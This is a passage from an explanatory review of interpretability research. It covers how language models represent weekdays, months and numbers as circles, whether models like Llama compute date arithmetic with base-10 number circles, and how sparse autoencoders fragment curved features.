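Finally, Gupta and colleagues checked whether anything else in ordinary text might fill the gaps between the days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. At first the clusters looked smeared, because activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart.

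They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane. In each of the remaining 32,799, they replaced the final word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes any effect the preceding text has on all the days equally. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared, so context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

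Every excerpt ends in the name of one of the seven days, so seven clusters are less surprising. None could end in "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. That word seems to fill a gap, although it more plausibly means both days than a moment between them.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, an SAE can represent weekdays fairly well. An activation would be roughly the sum of a contribution from the context, a vector shared by all the days, and one of seven directions whose strength falls as the text becomes less certain. That last term has the same form as an SAE latent, which has a direction and a variable strength.

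### Why late steering looks smooth

Gupta and colleagues accept that steering at layer 28 changes the output smoothly, but they attribute this to how few layers remain, so that the activation translates almost directly into logits. An activation halfway between those for Monday and Tuesday then gives both days substantial probability, whether or not the model ever represents anything between them. After steering at layer 2, most of the model still has to process the blended activation, and the later layers can push it towards one day or the other.

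They checked this on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day named in the question at layer 2 produced steps, and steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The first intervention moves the day in the question and the second moves the answer, so they differ in more than depth. At layer 2 the answer position doesn't contain the answer yet. Decoding the correct day from it succeeded 12% of the time, slightly below chance, and accuracy didn't pass 80% until layer 18.

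Shinkle and Heimersheim's results support the explanation. Their plateaus grew flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, with more layers between the blend and the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, removed the plateaus. Freezing the attention outputs, which carry information between positions, made little difference.

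But they also found these steps between ordinary pairs of texts that don't involve a ring. Many pairs of inputs may therefore produce steps after early steering and smooth changes after late steering. If so, neither pattern is specific to how models represent weekdays.

### Does low sensitivity mark a real state?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that real text produces. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations with synthetic ones that had similar overall statistics, and found that sensitivity at a single point didn't distinguish the two.

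Sensitivity along the path between two activations was more informative. It rose to a ridge between two real activations, while two synthetic activations generally shared one low region. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs very well in all the models tested. This suggests that the ridges between weekdays are a better sign of distinct states than the dips at each weekday. However, the real pairs came from randomly chosen text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ridge would also appear between two nearby values of one continuous quantity.

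*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) interprets plateaus as error correction. A model that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so later layers may remove small deviations as noise. The paper reports that, in six models, activations left the plateau sooner along directions that probably correspond to features than along mixtures of two such directions. If this account is right, the staircase shows how later layers respond to a small displacement from Monday, and the layer 2 representation itself could still be continuous.

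The other main limit is the choice of concept. Weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Engels, Michaud and Fel, who worked on the earlier papers, commented on a draft, but no published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

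### Colours, temperatures and numbers

Images can change in much smaller steps than words, which makes it easier to look for intermediate activations. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested vision-language models on sequences of 11 images. In one sequence, the colour changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and the representations moved gradually too. The paper calls this "consistent with continuity" and notes that training on language could have collapsed the images into discrete categories.

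*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that hues form a continuous closed curve, but the ones English speakers would call green bunch tightly together. A colour ring can apparently be continuous and still reflect a vocabulary with only a few colour words.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied how a language model represents a probability distribution whose mean ranged from 300 to 700. Any mean in that range is valid, so the points between the measured ones have an obvious meaning. Steering along a fitted curve kept the outputs much closer to the intended distributions than steering in a straight line. Bhalla and colleagues also steered smoothly between averages for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature.

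Wurgaft and colleagues' clearest example of a continuous curve came from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car can be anywhere along the slope, and frames from real runs supplied activations all along the curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. When they steered in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

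These experiments make continuous manifolds plausible for some concepts, but none of them maps how sensitive a late layer is to changes in an early one, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays. Good controls would be temperature and a model's running count of the characters in a line of text, which looks more continuous than the days do. If a model also moves in steps between 20 and 21 degrees, the steps probably reflect how these networks process any input, and the clock-time experiment would be the main evidence left for seven separate days.

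## Does the model calculate with the circle?

There was good reason to expect a model to use the weekday circle to work out dates. Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with the circles they learn, and working out the day of the week is addition modulo 7.

### Adding by rotation

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained small networks on modular addition and represented every number by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Each network had to learn a vector for each symbol. While a network could only repeat its training examples, the vectors had no visible order. Once it could add pairs it hadn't seen, they formed a circle. ("Grokking" is the name for this kind of late success, which can come long after a network has memorised its examples.)

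In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network uses its circles. They built a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, and taught it to add modulo 113 by training it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and reads off the number at the resulting angle.

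Here is how that would work for "three days after Friday". On the idealised ring, with Monday at 0°, Friday is at 205.7°, and its coordinates are (−0.901, −0.434). Three days is a turn of 154.3°, which has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434. The network has only the sines and cosines, so it can't add the angles directly, but two identities from school trigonometry give the sine and cosine of the sum:

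$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a \cos b + \cos a \sin b$$

The cosine is 0.812 + 0.188 = 1 and the sine is 0, which gives Monday's position, (1, 0). To pick an answer, the network scores each day by the cosine of its angle from the result. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. The network needs no special step to pass the end of the week, because 360° and 0° are the same angle.

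On one ring, 113 numbers would be too close together, since the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues mainly used five rings. Adding one to a number moves its point 14/113 of a turn on one ring, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the scores from all five are added with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

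*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this analysis to multiplication, describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. Rotation, nicknamed the "clock" algorithm, isn't the only possibility even in small networks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) notes that some of them seem to use a rival method called "pizza".

### Replacing the day in the question

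Engels and colleagues tested language models on 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, even though it has clear rings for both days and months, so a model can have the ring without being able to do the arithmetic. The two larger models failed at explicit modular arithmetic such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

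The researchers then moved days around the circle using a probe built for the purpose instead of the SAE's plane, again averaging out everything else. They fitted the probe to the top five principal components at the day or month token, at each layer of Mistral and Llama, and compared the effect with that of replacing the whole activation.

In the early layers, changing the circle's two coordinates worked almost as well as replacing all 4,096, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components and leaving the rest alone, probably because the rest still contained information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

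In another test, they moved the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to 2,100 positions inside, on and outside the circle. The model's answer depended on the activation's angle around the circle, which is consistent with the spokes that Gupta and colleagues later found.

These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the day from this plane, but much weaker evidence of how the model gets from Friday to Monday. Seven well-separated points in any order would let a later layer tell the days apart, and it could then look up the answer or count.

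Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might be using a clock or pizza algorithm, because they found a second circle, representing the answer, at the last token. This circle didn't show up in the principal components, but it appeared in Mistral's layer 25 after they subtracted the parts of the activations that depended only on the starting day or only on the duration. But the answers would form a circle whether the model computed them by rotation or by another method.

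Mistral's mistakes also fit poorly with rotation. Of its 18 wrong weekday answers, 16 were on questions that added five, six or seven days, and it failed all seven questions that asked for the day seven days later. Adding seven days is one full turn, which should be as easy as any other rotation. This is only a hint, since the model may just tend not to repeat a day already in the question.

### Six plus August

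In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked at the step in between. They found that Llama 3.1 8B instead answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for plain sums, and then converting 14 into February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it treats January as a starting point, whereas on a circle the step from December to January is like any other. For gaps of up to a year, the reported percentages work out to 66 correct answers out of 66 when the answer falls in the same calendar year, and 52 out of 78 when it falls in the next. The effect is much weaker for weekdays. With weeks starting on Monday, the model gets 20 out of 21 right when the answer falls in the same week, and 25 out of 28 when it falls in the next.

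To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions that contain one particular piece of information, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If the right directions are swapped from the first prompt into the second, the model should behave as if the question were "two months after October" and answer December. The swap is

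$$x' = x_1 + RR^{\top}(x_2 - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is the activation to change, $x_2$ is the one to copy from, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Training adjusts $R$, and leaves the model itself alone, until the swap has the intended effect as often as possible. The researchers ran separate searches for the starting day, the duration and the answer, at every layer, on the last token of the prompt. They allowed up to 8 directions for weekdays and months and up to 16 for hours and plain sums.

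Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping the starting day worked 98.7% of the time and swapping the duration worked 98.5% of the time. Just after it, neither swap worked cleanly any longer, but swapping the answer worked 98.3% of the time. The MLP therefore seems to take in a day and a duration and output the answer. Months and hours followed the same pattern at the same layer. So did plain sums, though their two inputs were harder to separate, and swapping either one worked only a little over 60% of the time.

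The 98% figures are somewhat inflated. The model answered only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, and the researchers drew both the training pairs and the test pairs from those, so the test mostly recombined questions already used in the search. The location still looks right, because it matches the layer where Gupta and colleagues could first decode the answer reliably.

### Patching between sums and dates

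If the result at layer 18 is an ordinary number, it should be transferable between a calendar question and a plain sum. Feucht and colleagues tried this both ways, using the answer directions for the two tasks together.

First they ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the result into questions about months. The model should then answer February whatever the question was, because 14 is two more than 12. On the month questions, it gave the expected answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the patch. On all three calendar tasks, patching at the best layer worked at least 40% of the time, well above chance.

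They then patched "six months after August" into unrelated sums. Over 60% of the time, the model answered with the month's number plus the gap (here, 8 + 6 = 14) or exactly 100 more than that (114). It never answered with the name of a month.

This second experiment is very hard to reconcile with rotation around a ring of months. On such a ring, 3 and 15 are the same point, March. The patched activations must have distinguished them, because the model gave different numbers for questions whose answers were the same month. When Llama got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", patching still gave the right total (here 30) in 63% of cases. Many of its mistakes must therefore happen later, when it converts the number into a month.

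Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circles directly. They could recover the weekday circle at the starting day's token in many successive layers, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer itself had appeared at layer 18.

On its own, this absence would be weak evidence. The search covered only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues could see their answer circle in Mistral only after subtracting the inputs. The search could therefore have missed a faint weekday circle at layer 18. The patching results don't have this problem, since they depend on what the model does with the activation.

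### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

The layer 18 machinery does use circles, but they belong to numbers and not to days or months. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to predict

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

where $n$ is the total and $T$ is the period, the number of steps before the pattern repeats. They tried every period up to 150 and settled on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a decimal number system. Applied to calendar questions, the same probes found the same circles. There was no special role for 7 or 12.

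Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article to the paper, works through 6 + 8. The number 6 leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 6 when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and the number 8 leaves 0, 3 and 8. Adding these circle by circle gives 0, 4 and 4, the remainders of 14. The number 24 has the same remainders, so the model needs the longer periods to tell it apart from 14.

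The circles for 2 and 5 probably help the model tell neighbouring numbers apart, even though the remainder after division by 10 already determines the remainders for 2 and 5. The "circle" for 2 is a line, because the sine is always zero for whole numbers. Neighbouring numbers are at opposite ends of this line but 36° apart on the circle for 10. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track odd and even totals, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

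The researchers picked out 28 neurons (single units of an MLP) at layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, whose output lay largely within the answer directions for plain sums. Of these, 15 also met the threshold for weekdays and 16 for months. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, when those 28 neurons are switched off and when all the other neurons in the same MLP are switched off instead. The calendar rows cover gaps of up to one full cycle.

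| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 |

The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Those in the group for 5, for example, fire in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write to the circle for 5. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the duration. The trigonometric identities require products like these. Rotation may therefore be a fair description of the sum after all, but on circles for 5 and 10 instead of 7 and 12.

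The steering evidence is less complete. Feucht and colleagues took questions such as "four months after March", where the total is 7, and set the number circles to 6 to see whether the model would answer June. On average, this kind of steering worked for every task. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied a lot between prompts. Steering mostly failed on "Three months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A change that large could also work by overwhelming whatever else the later layers use.

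### How does Llama number the days?

Months have standard numbers (August is 8), but days of the week don't, and the weekday results are less tidy. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into plain sums, the totals came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

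The two schemes may be compatible. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles for 2, 5 and 10, which determine just the last digit of the total. If Monday is 5, it is also 12, because weekdays repeat every seven days, so the totals from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday. Their last digits are 0 to 6, which is the numbering that worked best for steering. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Monday would be 5.

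The evidence for base-10 addition is therefore clearer for months and hours than for weekdays, the best-known circle. The best evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for weekdays is the loss of accuracy when the 28 neurons are turned off.

### What the weekday circle is for

Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the day, mostly before the model had combined the day with the duration. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the two. Their results are consistent if the weekday circle represents the day named in the question, such as Friday, and the model then does the addition on the number circles.

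Gupta and colleagues cite the second study to support the claim that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with that circle. They are right that the model doesn't use the circle to do the addition, but changing the weekday circle does change the model's answer.

Nobody has shown how the model turns a position on the weekday circle into a number, or how it later turns 14 into February. The weekday circle that appears at the last token from about layer 22 might play a part in that second conversion, or it might just be how the model stores the finished answer. The tests also covered only questions that count forwards, and the model could handle a question like "what month is four months before July?" differently.

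### Do other models do the same?

The full account comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues say they can't assume it holds for other models. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, but their experiments don't show how either model adds.

The number circles are much more widespread. Kantamneni and Tegmark found them in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The activations also have a component that grows steadily with the number, so the researchers describe the shape as a helix. In GPT-J, they replaced the activation for one of the numbers in a sum with a fitted helix with only nine components. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. The sum also appeared as a helix at the last token in all three models, but the researchers traced the individual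 parts of the mechanism only in GPT-J.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each decimal digit of a number on a separate circle. Moving a digit halfway round its circle, which adds 5 to it, often changed the number as expected. Mistral has both a weekday circle and number circles, so it could in principle handle dates as Llama 3.1 does. No one seems to have run the patching experiments that would show whether it does.

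Finding the number circles in another model wouldn't show that the model calculates with them either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in old-fashioned word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same data, although its pattern with period 10 was stronger, because other variation between the numbers obscured it. Large and small pretrained transformers passed such tests, so patterns that a probe can read are common too, but it still takes an intervention to find out whether a model uses them to add.

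### Who found which circle?

The weekday circle came from an SAE, with a good deal of human help, but the circles the model uses to add came from probes. Researchers trained the probes on labelled totals, for a list of periods chosen in advance, and confirmed the circles by intervening on the model. They knew from earlier work what to look for, and Goodfire says its team wouldn't have found the mechanism without that knowledge.

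This doesn't show that an SAE would have missed them. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral but searched for clusters only at layer 8, and Feucht and colleagues didn't use an SAE. But it does mean that the best-known success of SAEs in this area concerns the input to a calculation. Someone who knew how small networks add, and had only the weekday cluster, would probably have guessed wrongly that Llama rotates Friday by three sevenths of a turn.

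## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a curved feature?

The SAE had spread the weekday circle over many latents, so Engels and colleagues could see it only after grouping latents. This spreading is largely due to the SAE's training objective, and a circle of radius 1 is enough to show why.

### Why cut up a circle?

Suppose an SAE has $n$ decoder directions spaced evenly around the circle, and only one latent fires at a time. If a point lies at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that latent is $\cos\theta$. The part left over is at right angles to the direction and has length $\sin\theta$. Points halfway between two directions are the worst placed. There $\theta$ is $\pi/n$, so the largest error is

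$$\sin(\pi/n)$$

This is 0.43 for seven directions, 0.26 for 12 and 0.03 for 100.

If two latents can fire together, three directions are enough. With the directions 120° apart, every point on the circle is an exact sum of the two directions on either side of it. For example, the point at 60° is the sum of the directions at 0° and 120°:

$$(1, 0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)$$

A fourth latent doesn't improve the reconstruction, but it does lower the sparsity penalty. Both latents in this sum have strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing at 60° would need a strength of 1, which halves the penalty. Adding directions therefore keeps lowering the penalty even after the reconstruction error has reached zero.

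| Directions | Worst error, one latent active | Variance lost, one latent active | Average total strength, two latents active and no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 6.4% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03% | 1.00 |

The last column assumes the best possible strengths. A standard encoder computes each strength with one dot product and a ReLU, so it can only approximate them.

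*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) points out that the same argument works for any shape. When two latents with different directions add up to a vector, the vector's length is less than the sum of their strengths, so one latent aligned with the vector would reconstruct it equally well for a smaller penalty. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary could have one for every data point, although points on the same ray from the constant vector can share one. The seven days of the week would need only seven latents, however much their intensity varied, but there is no limit to the number a continuous circle could use.

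Many newer SAEs don't penalise strength. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that a tight limit on active latents also favours cutting up a manifold. Reconstructing a point on a circle exactly generally takes two active latents. With 12 directions, one active latent is enough to keep all but 2.3% of the circle's variance, so the other can be used for an unrelated feature.

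Results from trained SAEs partly support this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs, which reduced the loss slightly. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. For a circle that means four latents, probably one for each direction along two axes.

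The encoder may be the reason. A latent fires when its dot product with the activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires on a circle of radius 1 only for points within 26° of its direction. At radius 2 it fires for points up to 63° away, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. A single threshold therefore can't select a narrow range of angles at every distance, even though an ideal dictionary would still have a latent for each ray.

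Michaud and colleagues consider the toy circle with varying distances from the centre more realistic. Distances in the weekday ring do vary, because activations move towards the centre when the day is uncertain, but the range is much smaller than the fourfold one in the toy experiment, so it isn't obvious which toy circle is closer to the real case.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues set out to define what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold correctly. They model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds, though they don't claim that real networks fit this model exactly.

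A position on a circle takes one number to specify, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. For an SAE, the relevant dimension is that of the flat space containing the feature, $k$, because the decoder can only add up directions. This dimension is 2 for a circle, 3 for a sphere and 4 for the type of torus (the surface of a doughnut) that Bhalla and colleagues use.

An SAE captures a manifold, to within some error $\varepsilon$, if there is a fixed group $G$ of at most $k$ latents such that

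$$\left\|m - \sum_{i \in G} f_i d_i\right\| \le \varepsilon$$

for every point $m$ on the manifold. The same few latents have to work everywhere on the shape, and each latent's strength then acts as a coordinate.

This standard is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs. Because latent strengths can't be negative, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three latents unless the constant vector shifts it. Fel and colleagues point out more generally that non-negative strengths confine a group of latents to a cone.

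Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture will happen. It requires a dictionary that contains $k$ directions spanning exactly the right flat space, and an SAE that reconstructs the manifold with a small error. It also requires the dictionary to be incoherent, which means that no two of its directions are too closely aligned. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring signs, the condition is

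$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}$$

If all these conditions hold, an idealised encoder captures the manifold with an error at most a constant multiple of the reconstruction error. Incoherence matters because a stray direction close to the plane of a circle might fit some points on the circle better than either of the two directions that span the plane. The encoder would then use the stray direction for those points, and the group would no longer be fixed.

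For a circle, $\mu$ has to be below 1/3, so every pair of directions in the dictionary must be between 70.5° and 109.5° apart. For a sphere the limit is 1/5, which narrows the range to between 78.5° and 101.5°. Real dictionaries don't meet either limit. The links that Engels and colleagues used to cluster Mistral's latents all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Even the three directions 120° apart exceed the limit for a circle, since their cosine similarity is −0.5 and $\mu$ depends on the absolute value.

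The idealised encoder is also better than a real one. It picks latents one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits what remains of the activation, whereas an SAE computes all its latents in one step. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right $k$ directions, but training may never produce them. So it is best read as describing favourable conditions, most of which trained SAEs don't meet.

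Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways capture can fail. In shattering, each latent fires on its own piece of the manifold, and the pieces hardly overlap. An SAE would shatter the weekday circle if it had one latent for each day and each fired alone. In dilution, several latents fire at each point, the parts of the manifold they fire on overlap, and no small group of latents accounts for the whole manifold. Suppose 20 latents share the weekday circle and a different set of four or five fires for each day. Monday and Tuesday might have three latents in common, while Monday and Thursday have none.

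They consider dilution the "genuinely problematic regime". Shattering at least gives each latent a clear meaning, much as each place cell in the brain fires when an animal is in a particular spot.

Even if shattered latents act as landmarks, they have an advantage over a dictionary of points, which would describe each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary of points can't separate manifolds that are added together. A point close to real activations would represent a combination, such as Monday in a legal document, and so would lie some distance from the weekday circle itself. Because latents are directions, the weekday latents can contribute the same vector whatever else the activation contains.

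### A test with known shapes

To see which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 known manifolds, with six versions of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments). They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate the loss, and placed each in a randomly oriented flat space within 128 dimensions. Every data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds, plus negligible noise.

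They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active. For each manifold, they then picked, one at a time, the decoder directions that best explained its contribution. They switched off all the other latents and measured how much of the contribution the chosen latents could reconstruct. A score near 1 with only $k$ latents means that those latents capture the manifold.

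The SAE captured the manifolds best when it allowed about four active latents. With fewer, it split the manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired at every point, diluting the representation.

Four active latents is surprisingly few. The flat spaces of four randomly chosen shapes have about ten dimensions in total, so capturing them exactly should take around ten active latents. Four allows only one per shape. If a circle has only one latent active at a time, any two latents can account for at most half of its variance. Even the best setting must therefore have fallen well short of fully capturing most of the shapes. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, the groups matched the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the expected ten.

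The SAE had enough latents, however, so the problem was how training used them. All 48 shapes together need only about 126 dimensions, and two opposed latents per dimension would have used roughly half of the 512.

In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered only about 53% of the variance of each component. They matched each component to the single latent whose firing best predicted its presence, which lowers the score for any component that several latents represent together. The result shows that the shapes couldn't be recovered from single latents, but the SAE may still have preserved them across several.

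These tests are also easier than a real model because the researchers know every manifold in the data, and the shapes occur independently and equally often. In text, Monday comes up together with meetings and deadlines, and some concepts are thousands of times more common than others.

### Weekdays, temperatures and years in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five designs: a standard SAE with a penalty on how strongly latents fire, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK shares a fixed number of active latents across a batch of activations, JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations,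 16 out of 25 by the researchers' figures.

They collected activations for nine families of concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and the formality of a sentence. Most came from templated sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with the number varied. They then repeated the procedure from the artificial test, adding latents one by one and measuring how much of each manifold the latents could reconstruct.

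The score kept rising well past the manifold's dimension before levelling off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that none of the SAEs had a compact group of latents for these manifolds, and that the usual outcome is dilution. In their survey, Shi and colleagues interpret the result the same way but limit the conclusion to these experiments.

The main curve averages over manifolds and SAE designs, so it could hide an SAE that captured, say, the line of temperatures fairly well. What counts as the manifold is also less clear in a real model. The weekday activations came from 420 sentences of the form "It's {time} on {day}", which vary in the time as well as the day. If the score counts all the differences between these activations, some of the extra latents may represent the time, which lies mostly outside the weekday plane. The weaker waves that Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts in further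 dimensions would also take more latents to reconstruct.

These complications make the exact number of latents hard to interpret, but they don't explain how individual latents behave. Bhalla and colleagues found that most latents responded to limited stretches of a manifold. If the SAEs had captured the manifold, each latent's strength would have changed gradually over the whole shape. Adding latents extended the reconstruction patch by patch, with each patch nearly straight, much as a polygon approximates a curve.

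For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the ring and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each. Different days had different latents. A TopK SAE tended to divide the space between latents by angle, like slices of a cake, while the standard design divided it with straight cuts. This fits the threshold explanation of Michaud and colleagues' toy results. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents that fire most strongly, and if there is no bias, moving a point directly away from the origin doesn't change which ones those are. A TopK SAE may therefore still divide a ring among several latents even when intensity varies.

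The territories show only the strongest latent at each point, so we can't use them to distinguish shattering from dilution. A separate latent for each day also isn't obviously a bad description, because it would fit the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues describe.

In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the decade of a year and others to its final digit. A final-digit latent might fire for 1953, 1963 and 1973, covering one year in every ten rather than a single stretch of the timeline. Together, 20 decade latents and ten digit latents could identify all 199 years in the data. These SAEs seem to represent the year as two coordinates, each divided into steps, more than as a curve broken into fragments.

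A latent for years ending in 3 could also be just a latent for the token "3". Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1973 becomes "197" and "3", and the researchers recorded activations at the last token. Alternatively, the latent could cover one of ten pieces of the circle with period 10 that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model's arithmetic. The firing pattern is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would take an intervention or a comparison with the same digit in prices and page numbers.

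### Is a broken circle still a circle?

Bhalla and colleagues object that a manifold's shape is not visible in any single SAE latent, and people usually label and use single latents. They think this accounts for several known problems with SAEs. They don't argue that SAEs destroy manifolds. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must together preserve the shape.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, as you would expect if they are dividing up circles, which have no natural set of directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the decoder directions and the firing patterns on ordinary text both matched poorly. The firing patterns agreed much better on points from a single manifold. The SAEs had apparently divided the same shapes in different ways.

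That supports their explanation, although it doesn't show how much of the instability comes from manifolds. The activations for one manifold come from sentences that differ mainly in one respect, so any two SAEs that preserve those differences should agree to some extent. Ordinary text varies in thousands of ways. A fairer comparison would use an equally narrow set of sentences that differ in something other than position on a manifold.

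Steering with single latents is also often weak or unreliable. On the idealised weekday ring, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday's direction is (−0.90, 0.43). Adding Thursday's latent to a Monday activation with its normal strength of 1 gives (0.10, 0.43), which is well inside the ring and halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle. Adding it with strength 3 gives (−1.70, 1.30), which is still 12° short of Thursday and more than twice as far from the centre as any weekday. Steering the activation exactly to Thursday also requires removing Monday's contribution.

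The geometry makes this a plausible cause of bad steering, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test it. They steered by moving activations between averages, without using latents. An experiment could compare turning up a single latent with turning down Monday's latent while turning up Thursday's. If the second method worked as well as moving along the ring, the problem would be using one latent at a time, and the fragments would be good enough for steering.

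Someone defending SAEs could argue that they remain useful when their latents are grouped. Engels and colleagues recovered usable circles this way, and Bhalla and colleagues also group latents, by modelling which ones fire together. Goodfire, where most of Bhalla's team works, still calls SAEs useful for people who keep these limitations in mind.

The defence depends on the SAE having reconstructed the manifold, which a good overall score doesn't guarantee. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves out 15%, and a small manifold could fall entirely within that. Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. Shi and colleagues add that a latent for a very common feature incurs the sparsity penalty on a large share of inputs, so leaving the feature unreconstructed can give a lower training loss. Adding latents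 did progressively recover the shapes of the nine manifolds in Llama, but this check is only possible for manifolds that have already been identified.

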